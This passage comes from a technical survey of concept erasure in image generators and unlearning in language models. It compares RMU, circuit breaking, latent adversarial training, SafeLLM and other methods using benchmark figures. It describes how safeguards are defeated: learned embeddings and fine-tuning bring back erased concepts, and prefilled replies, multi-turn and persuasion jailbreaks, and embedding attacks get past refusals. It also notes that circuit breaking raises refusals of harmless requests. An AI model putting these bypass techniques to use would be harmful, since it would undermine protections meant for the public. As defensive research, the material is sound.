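|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |

Both judges found a large reduction in nudity on every set, but their estimates of the initial amount differ widely. NudeNet's errors probably affect many other results on newer generators, because most erasure papers rely on it and sharper, more realistic skin seems to trigger it more often.

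TEA leaves the denoising network untouched, so the network can still draw everything it could before. This makes TEA an extreme case of avoidance rather than destruction. For an open-weight model, this is a serious weakness, because an edited encoder is easy to move between generators, and anyone who has the original encoder can put it back just as easily. Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who change the weights, and they leave resistance to retraining for future work.

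### OPSD-Erase: training on the model's own half-finished pictures

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced their method in November 2026, attribute incomplete erasure to a mismatch between training and use. Suppose a developer wants the prompt "church" to produce a barn, and trains the network on half-finished churches from the original model. When a user asks for a church, the edited network's first steps steer the picture towards a barn. After a few more steps, the picture resembles neither the churches in the training data nor a finished barn, and the network hasn't been trained to continue from it.

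OPSD-Erase trains the network on the pictures it actually reaches. The edited network starts from noise and carries out all the steps itself with the prompt "church". At every step, a frozen copy of the original network takes the same half-finished picture and calculates the next one with the prompt "barn". The loss compares the two:

loss = ½ × ‖edited network's next latent for "church" − original network's next latent for "barn"‖²

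summed over all the steps. For harmless prompts, both networks receive the same prompt, and the same loss keeps the edited one close to the original. Training changes small sets of added weights in the attention layers. It costs more than simpler methods because the network has to generate new pictures throughout.

The researchers tested their diagnosis by measuring this mismatch at each step for OPSD-Erase and three older methods. One older method had trained on a fixed set of pictures from the original model, and its errors grew as the new pictures differed more from that set. The other two, including Unified Concept Editing, had substantial errors throughout. OPSD-Erase stayed close to its target, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove much by itself, because the measurement is almost the same as the loss that OPSD-Erase minimises.

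The tests on prompts are better evidence. On the five prompt sets in the table of SafeGen's later results, OPSD-Erase produced unsafe pictures between 0% and 2.0% of the time, and AdvUnlearn between 0.3% and 6.3%. OPSD-Erase also preserved ordinary pictures better than AdvUnlearn. Both methods are text-dependent, yet they produced unsafe pictures less often than SafeGen on every set except MMA-Diffusion, where OPSD-Erase's rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than SafeGen's. The problem with the early text-dependent edits seems to have been their narrow training more than their reliance on text.

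OPSD-Erase also works on Z-Image, a newer generator that predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of predicting the noise. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a version of Erased Stable Diffusion that they adapted to Z-Image. The first five columns of the table give the percentage of unsafe pictures. GenEval tests how well ordinary pictures follow their prompts, and higher scores are better.

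| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Z-Image | 10.6 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 17.6 | 61.2 |
| Adapted Erased Stable Diffusion | 1.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 3.5 | 54.1 |
| OPSD-Erase | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 59.1 |

When seven broader categories, including violence and self-harm, were erased at once, the adapted method produced unsafe pictures 1.3% of the time, compared with 4.1% for OPSD-Erase and 12.2% for the unedited model. But it also largely stopped drawing what users asked for. Its GenEval score fell from 61.2 to 14.5, while OPSD-Erase scored 55.2.

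The test closest to the steeple prompt used the cats and dogs again. Zheng and colleagues trained each edit on simple English templates, then also tested it on reworded prompts, half of them in Chinese. On Z-Image, the adapted version of Erased Stable Diffusion still drew a cat for 14% of the template prompts and 52% of the reworded ones. OPSD-Erase drew a cat for none of the template prompts and 0.5% of the reworded ones. It also removed ten objects, including bananas and umbrellas, from a single model, and none reappeared in the tests. Its advantage was smaller on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, because an earlier method also reduced cats to 1% for reworded prompts, though it lowered image quality somewhat.

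These prompts were reworded but not optimised against the edited model. Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but uses only text prompts and doesn't retrain the model. They haven't tested image prompts, which *Mind the Trojan Horse* used to get past SafeGen. The method also needs a suitable replacement for whatever it erases. A barn can replace a church, but if the developer chooses badly, the model may learn an unnatural or biased substitute.

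## Is an erased image concept gone, or only cut off from its words?

An image generator edited to erase the concept of a church may still be able to draw churches, even if it never does when asked. The edit may have removed what the network learned about how churches look, or it may only have stopped ordinary prompts from activating that knowledge. Researchers can't tell which from text prompts alone, so they have also tested these edited models with other kinds of input.

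### Learning a substitute for the erased word

Pham and colleagues suggested in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) that erasure methods might in effect be input filters inside the model. They tested this with Concept Inversion, which builds on a technique people use to teach a generator what their own pet looks like. A program supplies a new embedding in place of a word and adjusts it until the model's pictures resemble a few examples. The model's weights don't change, and the embedding usually doesn't match any word a person could type.

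In the test, Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example pictures with an image search, and has a fair amount of computing power. They did not let the attacker change the weights, because they considered retraining on pictures of the concept a trivial way to restore it.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that an image classifier recognised as the erased object, first with the object's name in the prompt and then with the learned input replacing the name. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 79.6% for churches and averaged 77.9% across ten objects.

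| Method | Church, by name | Church, learned input | Ten objects, by name | Ten objects, learned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.8 | 87.4 | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 10.0 | 82.2 | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.4 | 72.6 | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 56.2 | 65.6 | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Negative Prompt | 25.4 | 78.4 | 28.6 | 76.2 |
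| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 20.6 | 72.0 | 23.0 | 79.5 |

Erased Stable Diffusion generated recognisable churches slightly more often with the learned input than the unedited model did with the word "church". The results for Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion are less surprising, because both change only the guidance and not the network. The other five methods change the network's weights, but the learned input still brought back 40% to 60% of the objects on average.

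Attempts to recover the concept of churches after erasure with Forget-Me-Not all failed, but the method may have damaged more than that concept. Pham and colleagues found that models from which they couldn't recover a concept sometimes also produced poor images for unrelated prompts.

Pham and colleagues tested whether the learned input might itself carry the concept into the model. If an embedding fitted to 30 photographs of churches could describe a church to a network that had never seen one, the test would prove nothing about what the edit left behind. They first tried four film and game characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in the images used to train Stable Diffusion, while Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 appear rarely or not at all. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros. In both experiments, the learned input worked much worse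 for whatever was missing or rare in the training data.

This supports their reading, though the control is small and they present it as sample pictures, without success rates. An embedding learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style in the original model, which supports the same reading. The two models therefore still respond alike to that embedding, and the edit changed only how the model responds to the words it targeted.

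### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" no longer steers the picture towards a church, but the network can still draw one if something else steers it there. In destruction-based removal, the network becomes unlikely to produce a church under any guidance. The prompt may still push the picture towards a church, but the result is something similar that the network can still draw.

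They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, using four kinds of probe:

- **Searching for an input.** One program learned an embedding, as in Concept Inversion, and another, UnlearnDiffAtk, looked for a text prompt.
- **Giving visual context.** The erased model filled in a hole in a picture of the concept, or finished a picture that the original model had begun.
- **Adding noise.** Extra random noise after each denoising step let the picture wander away from its usual path.
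- **Watching the erasure happen.** Lu and colleagues tracked what the model drew for the erased word as the edit grew stronger.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased concept. Higher is better in the last column, which covers concepts the edit should have left alone.

| Method | Named in prompt | Learned input | Optimised prompt | Added noise | Begun by original, 5 of 50 steps | Begun by original, 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
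|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, wider edit | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
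| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful in the first column. The learned input brings back the concept in 71.2% of pictures after Unified Concept Editing, but in only 0.6% after gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make pictures of the concept less likely. But after gradient ascent, the model drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% after Unified Concept Editing.

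More thorough erasure generally did more damage to unrelated concepts, but the tradeoff varied. The two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion preserved unrelated concepts almost equally well, yet learned inputs recovered the erased concept half as often from the version that edited more of the network. The three methods with the highest recovery rates all edit only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network, as one would expect if they mainly cut the connection between the words and the picture.

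A method can also pass one probe and fail another. RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit on embeddings that still bring the concept back, resisted optimised prompts well (7.2%) but learned inputs poorly (58.2%). STEREO, which trains against attack prompts, did well on every probe in the table except the one using pictures that the original model had worked on for ten steps. In some cases, added noise brought back a church after both kinds of search had failed. Lu and colleagues picked the best match from 24 noisy pictures for each prompt, so a single attempt would succeed less often than the rate in the table's added-noise column.

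The fourth probe gave less direct evidence. As the edits grew stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to settle on one substitute for the erased concept, while those edited with Erased Stable Diffusion produced a wide variety of images. This fits the distinction, because a model that has lost only its guidance should produce almost anything, while one that still has guidance but can't generate a church should keep producing the same similar concept. Lu and colleagues don't treat the two categories as absolute, and they warn that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

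### What the original model supplies

Finishing a partial picture is a severe test because the original model has already done the part that the edit was meant to prevent. The early denoising steps settle the overall composition, so after ten steps the picture may already contain the outline of a nave and a steeple, and the erased model only has to continue it. It could do much of that using only a general ability to draw stone, windows and sky. Passing this test is therefore strong evidence that the concept was removed, while failing it is weaker evidence that the concept survived.

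It isn't a realistic attack either. Anyone who has the original model to start the picture could let it finish.

Testing a model by having it fill in a hole in a picture has a similar problem. The hole covered only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier scored the whole picture, including the parts of the church that Lu and colleagues had supplied. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7% on this measure, against 77.7% for the unedited model. The filled-in area alone is more informative. Task Vector, which had resisted learned inputs, filled the hole with recognisable pieces of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

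The same question applies to a newer test. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues changed the activations inside the erased model and left the prompt and weights alone. They first compared the original model's activations for matched prompts, such as one about a cat and one about a dog in the same scene, and used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, to break the difference into separate features. They then added a few dozen of the cat features to the erased model's activations while it generated new scenes.

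After erasure with Unified Concept Editing, activating selected features in the network brought back cats in 76% of pictures, fire hydrants in 92% and nudity in 59%. Random features at the same strengths brought them back in 0%, 4% and 5%, so recovery depends on which features are activated. But the same method recovered Van Gogh's style in only 15% of pictures, and Monet's style and Pikachu in none. Across the six erasure methods tested, most styles and copyrighted characters rarely came back.

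Shi and colleagues caution that the erased model might be assembling a cat from information it has just received, because the added features come from the original model. Some of the recovered pictures contained only fur or other parts. A failure to recover Monet doesn't prove that his style is gone, because other features or a different strength might have worked. The figures above also use the better of two ways of choosing layers for each concept.

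*TINA+* (2026) recovers erased concepts without using text, and tries to exclude recoveries that don't follow the model's normal image generation process. It reaches the same general conclusion as the 2023 work, that cutting the link between text and image doesn't remove the visual knowledge.

### A filter inside the weights

These results blur the contrast between input screening and capability removal. An edit to the weights can still work by recognising requests.

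The size of a closed-form edit's correction depends on how much the request's embedding overlaps with the erased concept's. A linear classifier calculates its score with the same arithmetic. A screening program refuses the request if the score crosses a threshold, while the edited layer has no threshold and redirects the picture. Neither affects a request whose embedding doesn't resemble anything the developer thought of.

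The edit still has an advantage over a separate filter, because a user who downloads the model can't leave the edit out. But most of the methods in the two tables change the weights without removing the capability. Gradient ascent comes closest to removing it, but also does the most damage to the rest of the model.

Some edits partly remove a concept and partly cut it off from its words. Learned inputs recovered erased concepts from the wider version of Erased Stable Diffusion about a third of the time, which suggests that the edit weakened the network's ability to generate them as well as its response to their names.

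### Damage to neighbouring concepts

An edit that affects more descriptions of a church is also likely to affect things that aren't churches. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with more than 100 concepts in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. If the erased concept was "cat", they checked whether the model still drew cats, whether synonyms such as "kitten" still produced them, and whether it could still draw tigers and cheetahs. They did the same for painters with similar styles. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised as matching the prompt. Lower figures are better in the first two columns, and higher figures are better in the last two.

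| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar-looking objects | Painters with similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 |

When Unified Concept Editing was used to erase cats, the model could still generate tigers, but it also still generated many cats. The other four methods lowered the model's score on similar-looking objects by about 20 percentage points, although they differed widely in how well they erased the target. The damage varied much more when the target was a painter. After Receler erased one artist, the model could reproduce similar artists only a third as often as before. Amara and colleagues concluded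 that these edited models weren't ready for deployment.

Erasing a concept from an image model mostly damages the model's ability to draw related concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect on 25 others in five groups, one of which consisted of churches, monasteries, bell cotes, domes and libraries. Erasing one breed of dog made the model worse at other breeds but hardly affected vehicles or musical instruments. Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first. Bell cotes and oboes were exceptions, because erasing almost any concept made the model worse at drawing them. It had drawn them correctly only about 60% of the time to begin with.

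The developer can limit the damage by choosing a good replacement. Bui and colleagues compared several replacements for each erased concept. A synonym did the least harm but also erased the least, while a blank prompt did about as much harm as something unrelated. The best choice was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer. For churches, that would favour a monastery over an empty landscape, though this swap wouldn't help a developer who objects to religious buildings in general.

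Standard quality scores can miss other side effects. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that attributes of an erased object could move to something else in the picture. After they erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering five erasure methods, reports that some of them made the generator's gender and ethnicity bias worse.

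### Erased concepts return after fine-tuning

People who download a generator often fine-tune it to add a style or a person. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this fine-tuning can undo an erasure even when none of the new pictures show the erased concept. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from a model and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other objects. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector recognised the erased person or object.

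| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The figures also rose on both tasks for the three other methods tested. Some models drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

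Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear diffusion model. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in certain directions, and the erased concept occupies directions of its own. If the two overlap, then

size of the push back towards the erased concept ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

where γ measures the overlap and 1 − α is the share of noise in the training picture. With an overlap of 0.04 and a noise share of 0.81, the push is at least 2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.36. It can be zero only if there is no overlap, which is unlikely for concepts as similar as two celebrities. The same push also moves the weights further when the new pictures vary little in the erased directions. Whether these bounds carry over to real, nonlinear generators is an open question.

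Unified Concept Editing was the weakest method against learned inputs in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but the strongest in this fine-tuning test. A learned input goes around the edited words, while fine-tuning on other celebrities is unlikely to change the model's response to those words much. An edit can therefore survive fine-tuning even if other inputs can still produce the concept. Stability is also of little use if the edit had little effect to begin with. For violence, self-harm and similar content, Unified Concept Editing left 64.9% of pictures unsafe before fine-tuning and 67.0% after.

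Less of an erased concept seems to come back when the fine-tuning material has less in common with it. *Erased but Recoverable* took models from which guns had been erased, fine-tuned them on four pictures of a dog, and tested them again. The figures below are the success rates of a prompt-optimising attack before and after three common kinds of fine-tuning.

| Method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
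|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 20% | 51% | 60% | 46% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 36% | 48% | 42% | 56% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 48% | 40% | 38% |
| ResAlign | 36% | 56% | 36% | 34% |
| SHACE | 10% | 16% | 18% | 22% |

SHACE, the study's own method, is based on the observation that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, barely change during fine-tuning. If an erasure has altered these heads, fine-tuning tends to move them back towards their original behaviour. SHACE therefore finds the 30 most stable heads and leaves them unchanged, so that the erasure changes other parts of the network instead. When the same training was run without this protection, the attack success rate started lower, at 4%, but rose to 44% after DreamBooth.

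None of this stops someone who fine-tunes on the erased concept itself. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes an attempt to restore Van Gogh's style with 100 steps of training on imitations of his paintings. The study's own method, CeFlune, kept the style out of 99% of pictures before this training and 0% after it. Erased Stable Diffusion, Unified Concept Editing and two other methods kept it out of between 1.5% and 18.5% of pictures after the training.

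AdvUnlearn did far better, falling only from 92% to 72.5%. But AdvUnlearn normally edits the text encoder, and this retraining changed only the denoising network, so the result may show only that the retraining missed the edited part. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that no existing edit to the weights, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee against deliberate relearning.

### Does this matter for a hosted service?

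Most people who use an image generator through a company's website type words and can't supply a learned embedding, add features to the model's activations or give it a half-finished latent. An edit that only cuts the connection between words and pictures might be all the developer needs for these users.

This is a good reply to the most elaborate probes. A 71.2% recovery rate with learned inputs measures what remains in the network and doesn't predict how often customers will succeed. But ordinary words can also reach what remains. When Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as "car", got around the erasure more than 80% of the time in six categories. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes a model with Van Gogh's style erased that still painted in that style when asked for a starry night. *EMMA* likewise found that existing methods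 struggle when a prompt refers to the erased concept indirectly, as the steeple prompt does.

Better training can close part of this gap. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao et al., 2025) compared ordinary prompts with optimised text prompts for ten kinds of object. The optimised prompts raised the share of pictures containing the erased object from 26.5% to 66.7% for Erased Stable Diffusion, and from 18.5% to 36.9% for Unified Concept Editing. For Receler, which uses attack prompts in training, the share stayed at about 15%. A developer who needs protection only against text prompts has reason to prefer such methods, even though some of the concept may remain in the weights.

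Many services accept images as well as text. Image editors often convert a user's picture into the noise from which the generator would have produced it, then generate a new version from that noise. Weng and colleagues tested this with a blank prompt, using the erased model for the conversion. With erasure methods that don't use adversarial training, erased objects reappeared more than 90% of the time. Part of that result is copying, since the user has already supplied a picture of the object, but a company may still not want its editor to produce polished variations of a forbidden picture. The researchers propose keeping a copy of the model from before the erasure, using it to locate the object in the half-finished picture, and replacing that area with fresh noise. This lowered the rate by up to 40%, but it works only where the developer controls the generation process.

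A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model would also have to retest it after each round of fine-tuning, in case an erased concept had returned.

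## Does editing a trained language model remove what it knows?

Developers edit trained language models to make them decline forbidden requests (refusal training), to disrupt their processing of harmful material (circuit breaking), or to remove their knowledge of it (unlearning). These aims are easy to confuse because in each case a user who asks a forbidden question gets no useful answer. The evidence suggests that most unlearning methods disrupt the model's processing and leave much of the knowledge in place.

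Suppose a developer doesn't want a language model to help anyone build a church. Refusal training pairs requests about building churches with refusals, and minimises

refusal loss = −log(probability of the refusal, given the request)

If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at a probability of 0.99 it is 0.01. The loss doesn't measure what the model would write if its reply began differently. Some attacks therefore supply the start of a helpful reply, which the model then continues. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested such an attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had trained to refuse. The model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when the researchers sent only the request, and with 84.9% when they also supplied the start of the reply, so it still had knowledge that it didn't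 reveal when it refused.

### An exam for dangerous knowledge

Researchers usually test unlearning with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to, but not the same as, what a weapon-maker would need, so publishing them doesn't itself help anyone make a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Researchers use a general exam, MMLU, to measure how much the edit has damaged the model's other knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still describes the ideal result as about 25% on WMDP with an unchanged MMLU score.

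A low WMDP score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that adding instructions to the prompt lowered a model's scores in all three subjects. The instructions did not change the model's weights, yet the scores came within 2% of those from SSD, an early unlearning method.

### RMU: sending activations to a random place

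RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the exam. It compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises a sum of two losses:

forget loss = ‖new activations on forbidden text − c × random vector‖²

retain loss = ‖new activations on harmless text − original activations‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

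The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The random vector stays the same throughout training. Because c is large, forbidden text ends up with activations far from anything the model normally produces, so the later layers receive no meaningful input. The retain loss keeps the activations on other text where they were.

CUT, an earlier version of RMU, was meant to make a model process forbidden text more as a novice would. It took the model's activations for a prompt describing it as a novice in a subject, subtracted those for a prompt describing it as an expert, and pushed the activations on forbidden text in the resulting direction. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, and MMLU only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On the larger Yi-34B, biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. RMU replaced the novice direction with a random one, unrelated to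 how an uninformed reader would process the text.

Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers. They also took their harmless text from Wikipedia, because harmless biology papers tended to teach the model what the forget loss was removing.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, examined why a Zephyr-7B model edited with RMU scored low on the biology questions. Only 40% of its answers consisted of one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers scored every malformed answer at 25%, so the overall result was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. The edited model therefore failed mainly by not answering in the required form. However, choosing the letter to which it gave the highest probability produced similar scores, so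 the malformed answers weren't hiding a clear answer.

### Circuit breaking: turning activations away

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking to stop a model from completing harmful replies, however the attacker brings them about. They train on a collection of harmful replies, often without the requests, so that the model's habit of refusing doesn't interfere. The loss depends on the angle between the original activations and the new ones:

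cosine similarity = (original · new) / (‖original‖ × ‖new‖)

circuit-breaking loss = the cosine similarity, or 0 if it is negative

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the original activations on a sentence about building a steeple are just two numbers, (3, 4). If training changes them to (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, so the loss has barely fallen. Once they reach (4, −3), the similarity is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0, and this part of the training stops.

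The table compares this loss with RMU's forget loss, for which the invented target is (6, −8).

| New activations | Cosine similarity | Circuit-breaking loss | RMU forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 | 153 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 125 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 200 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 97 |
| (6, −8) | −0.28 | 0 | 0 |

RMU trains activations toward a single target, while circuit breaking allows any activations at least 90 degrees from the original. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, so many directions meet this condition. Doubling a vector's length, as from (4, 3) to (8, 6), doesn't change the circuit-breaking loss. When Zou and colleagues tried a version of RMU's loss for circuit breaking, training failed to converge.

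A retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary conversations and refusals close to the original model's. Training starts with all the weight on the circuit-breaking loss and gradually shifts it until both losses count equally.

Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. When they gave the edited Llama model the beginning of a harmful reply, its activations turned sharply away from the original model's from layer 10 onwards, before it had generated any text. The earlier layers still processed the text much as before. This suggests that circuit breaking depends on the network detecting harmful material before disrupting it. The researchers also trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, and each was most robust in its own category, which supports the same interpretation.

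After circuit breaking, the share of requests the Llama model refused in ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. An edit that relies on recognizing harmful content can therefore make a model refuse harmless requests, much as a filter can block them.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training tries to make an edit hold when something disturbs the model's activations. ("Latent" here refers to activations, not to the compressed picture in an image generator.) In its general form, the method chooses weights that minimise

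the largest loss that any disturbance δ can cause, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In each round, a program first looks for a disturbance, no longer than ε, that brings back the unwanted behaviour. Training then adjusts the weights so that the behaviour stays suppressed despite the disturbance. The loss can come from refusal training or from an unlearning method such as RMU.

Suppose a model answers a question about churches whenever a number inside it is above 0, and an edit has lowered that number to −1. A disturbance of 2 would raise it to 1 and bring back the answer. If ε, the largest disturbance the edit must withstand, is set to 2, training continues until the number is below −2. AdvUnlearn, the image-generator method, searches for attack prompts instead of disturbing the activations directly. Disturbing the activations could cover many prompts that nobody has thought of, if those prompts have similar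 effects inside the network.

### Tests with prompts that filters miss

In Zou and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. For attacks that supply the start of the model's reply, the rate on Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Attackers who could adjust the model's input embeddings directly still succeeded 9.6% of the time. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) raised that rate to 100% with a few changes to the attack. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong, which is fair for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one.

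Xu and colleagues later tested circuit breaking alongside Llama Guard, which screened the prompts. The table shows how much each defence reduced the attack success rate, as a percentage of the rate without it.

| Attack | Llama Guard, on Llama | Circuit breaking, on Llama | Llama Guard, on Mistral | Circuit breaking, on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR: another model keeps rewriting the request | 0.0 | 76.4 | 24.5 | 46.5 |
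| AutoDAN-Turbo: another model develops strategies | 0.0 | 90.0 | 31.5 | 82.9 |
| PAP: ordinary persuasion | 35.9 | 96.2 | 33.4 | 67.6 |
| CodeAttacker: the request looks like programming | 93.0 | 28.7 | 95.8 | 80.1 |
| ActorBreaker: a conversation of several turns | 51.6 | 24.3 | 21.2 | 62.9 |

Circuit breaking did much better than Llama Guard against the first three attacks, which use fluent natural language. This supports Zou and colleagues' argument that designers don't have to anticipate every wording of a request if their defence is based on harmful replies. But Llama Guard did better against requests that looked like programming, especially on the Llama model.

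Circuit breaking was weaker against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Across all 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues tried on Llama, it reduced the success rate by a median of 87%, but it reduced ActorBreaker's by only 24%. ActorBreaker succeeded 68% of the time on the unprotected Llama model in their main comparison, so a 24% reduction would leave a success rate of about 51%. The corresponding figure for Mistral is about 28%. Zou and colleagues had designed and tested their method mainly for single exchanges. A conversation that approaches a harmful subject gradually may produce activations unlike those in the training examples.

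Jang and colleagues put reworded biology questions to models edited with eight methods. Rewording hardly changed the scores for most of the methods designed to remove knowledge, including RMU, or for circuit breaking, which researchers also use for unlearning. The exception was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), where adding irrelevant text before the question raised the score from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the unedited model. So ELM had hidden most of the knowledge it appeared to remove, at least for this model.

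### SafeLLM and JPU

Some newer methods use unlearning specifically to prevent jailbreaks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, first score the model's replies for harm, using an outside classifier and the model's own judgment. They then find the word that contributes most to a harmful reply and the layers that contribute most to that word. The last step edits the feedforward weights in those layers. Feedforward layers work on one token at a time and behave somewhat like a lookup table, in which a pattern called a key retrieves a value. The edit is the change Δ to the weights W that minimises

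‖(W + Δ) × harmful keys − replacement values‖² + λ × ‖Δ × harmless keys‖²

The calculation resembles the closed-form edits for image generators. As a single-number example, suppose the harmful key is 1, the harmless key is 0.5 and the harmful output needs to change by −2. If λ is 0, Δ is −2, which makes the full correction but also shifts the harmless output by −1. If λ is 4, Δ is −1, which makes half the correction and shifts the harmless output by −0.5.

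On harmful questions from the StrongReject collection, SafeLLM lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.7% to 6.2% on Vicuna-7B, from 84.1% to 7.9% on Llama-2-7B and from 90.0% to 6.8% on GPT-J-6B. Training on preferred replies, a common way to teach refusal, left rates of 14.5% to 24.5%. The paper states that SafeLLM had the lowest rate for every combination of model and attack, but its results include exceptions. For example, an older method called Safe Unlearning had a rate of 6.9% on Llama-2-7B, compared with SafeLLM's 7.9%.

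The researchers call the forgetting irreversible, but they report no attempt to retrain the edited models. Their attack prompts were prepared in advance, and they report none optimised against the edited models. One of their examples suggests that the edit suppresses harmful sentences more than the facts behind them. After unlearning a reply about poisoning a dog, the model could still explain accurately what the drug named in that reply does. They rightly present this as evidence that the edit preserved harmless knowledge, but it also means that the model retained knowledge of the drug.

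Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU* (Jailbreak Path Unlearning), examined a model that an earlier method, Eraser, had edited to forget harmful answers. Some jailbreaks still worked. In the middle layers, they used mostly weights that the edit hadn't targeted, and in the later layers their activity joined the usual route to a harmful reply.

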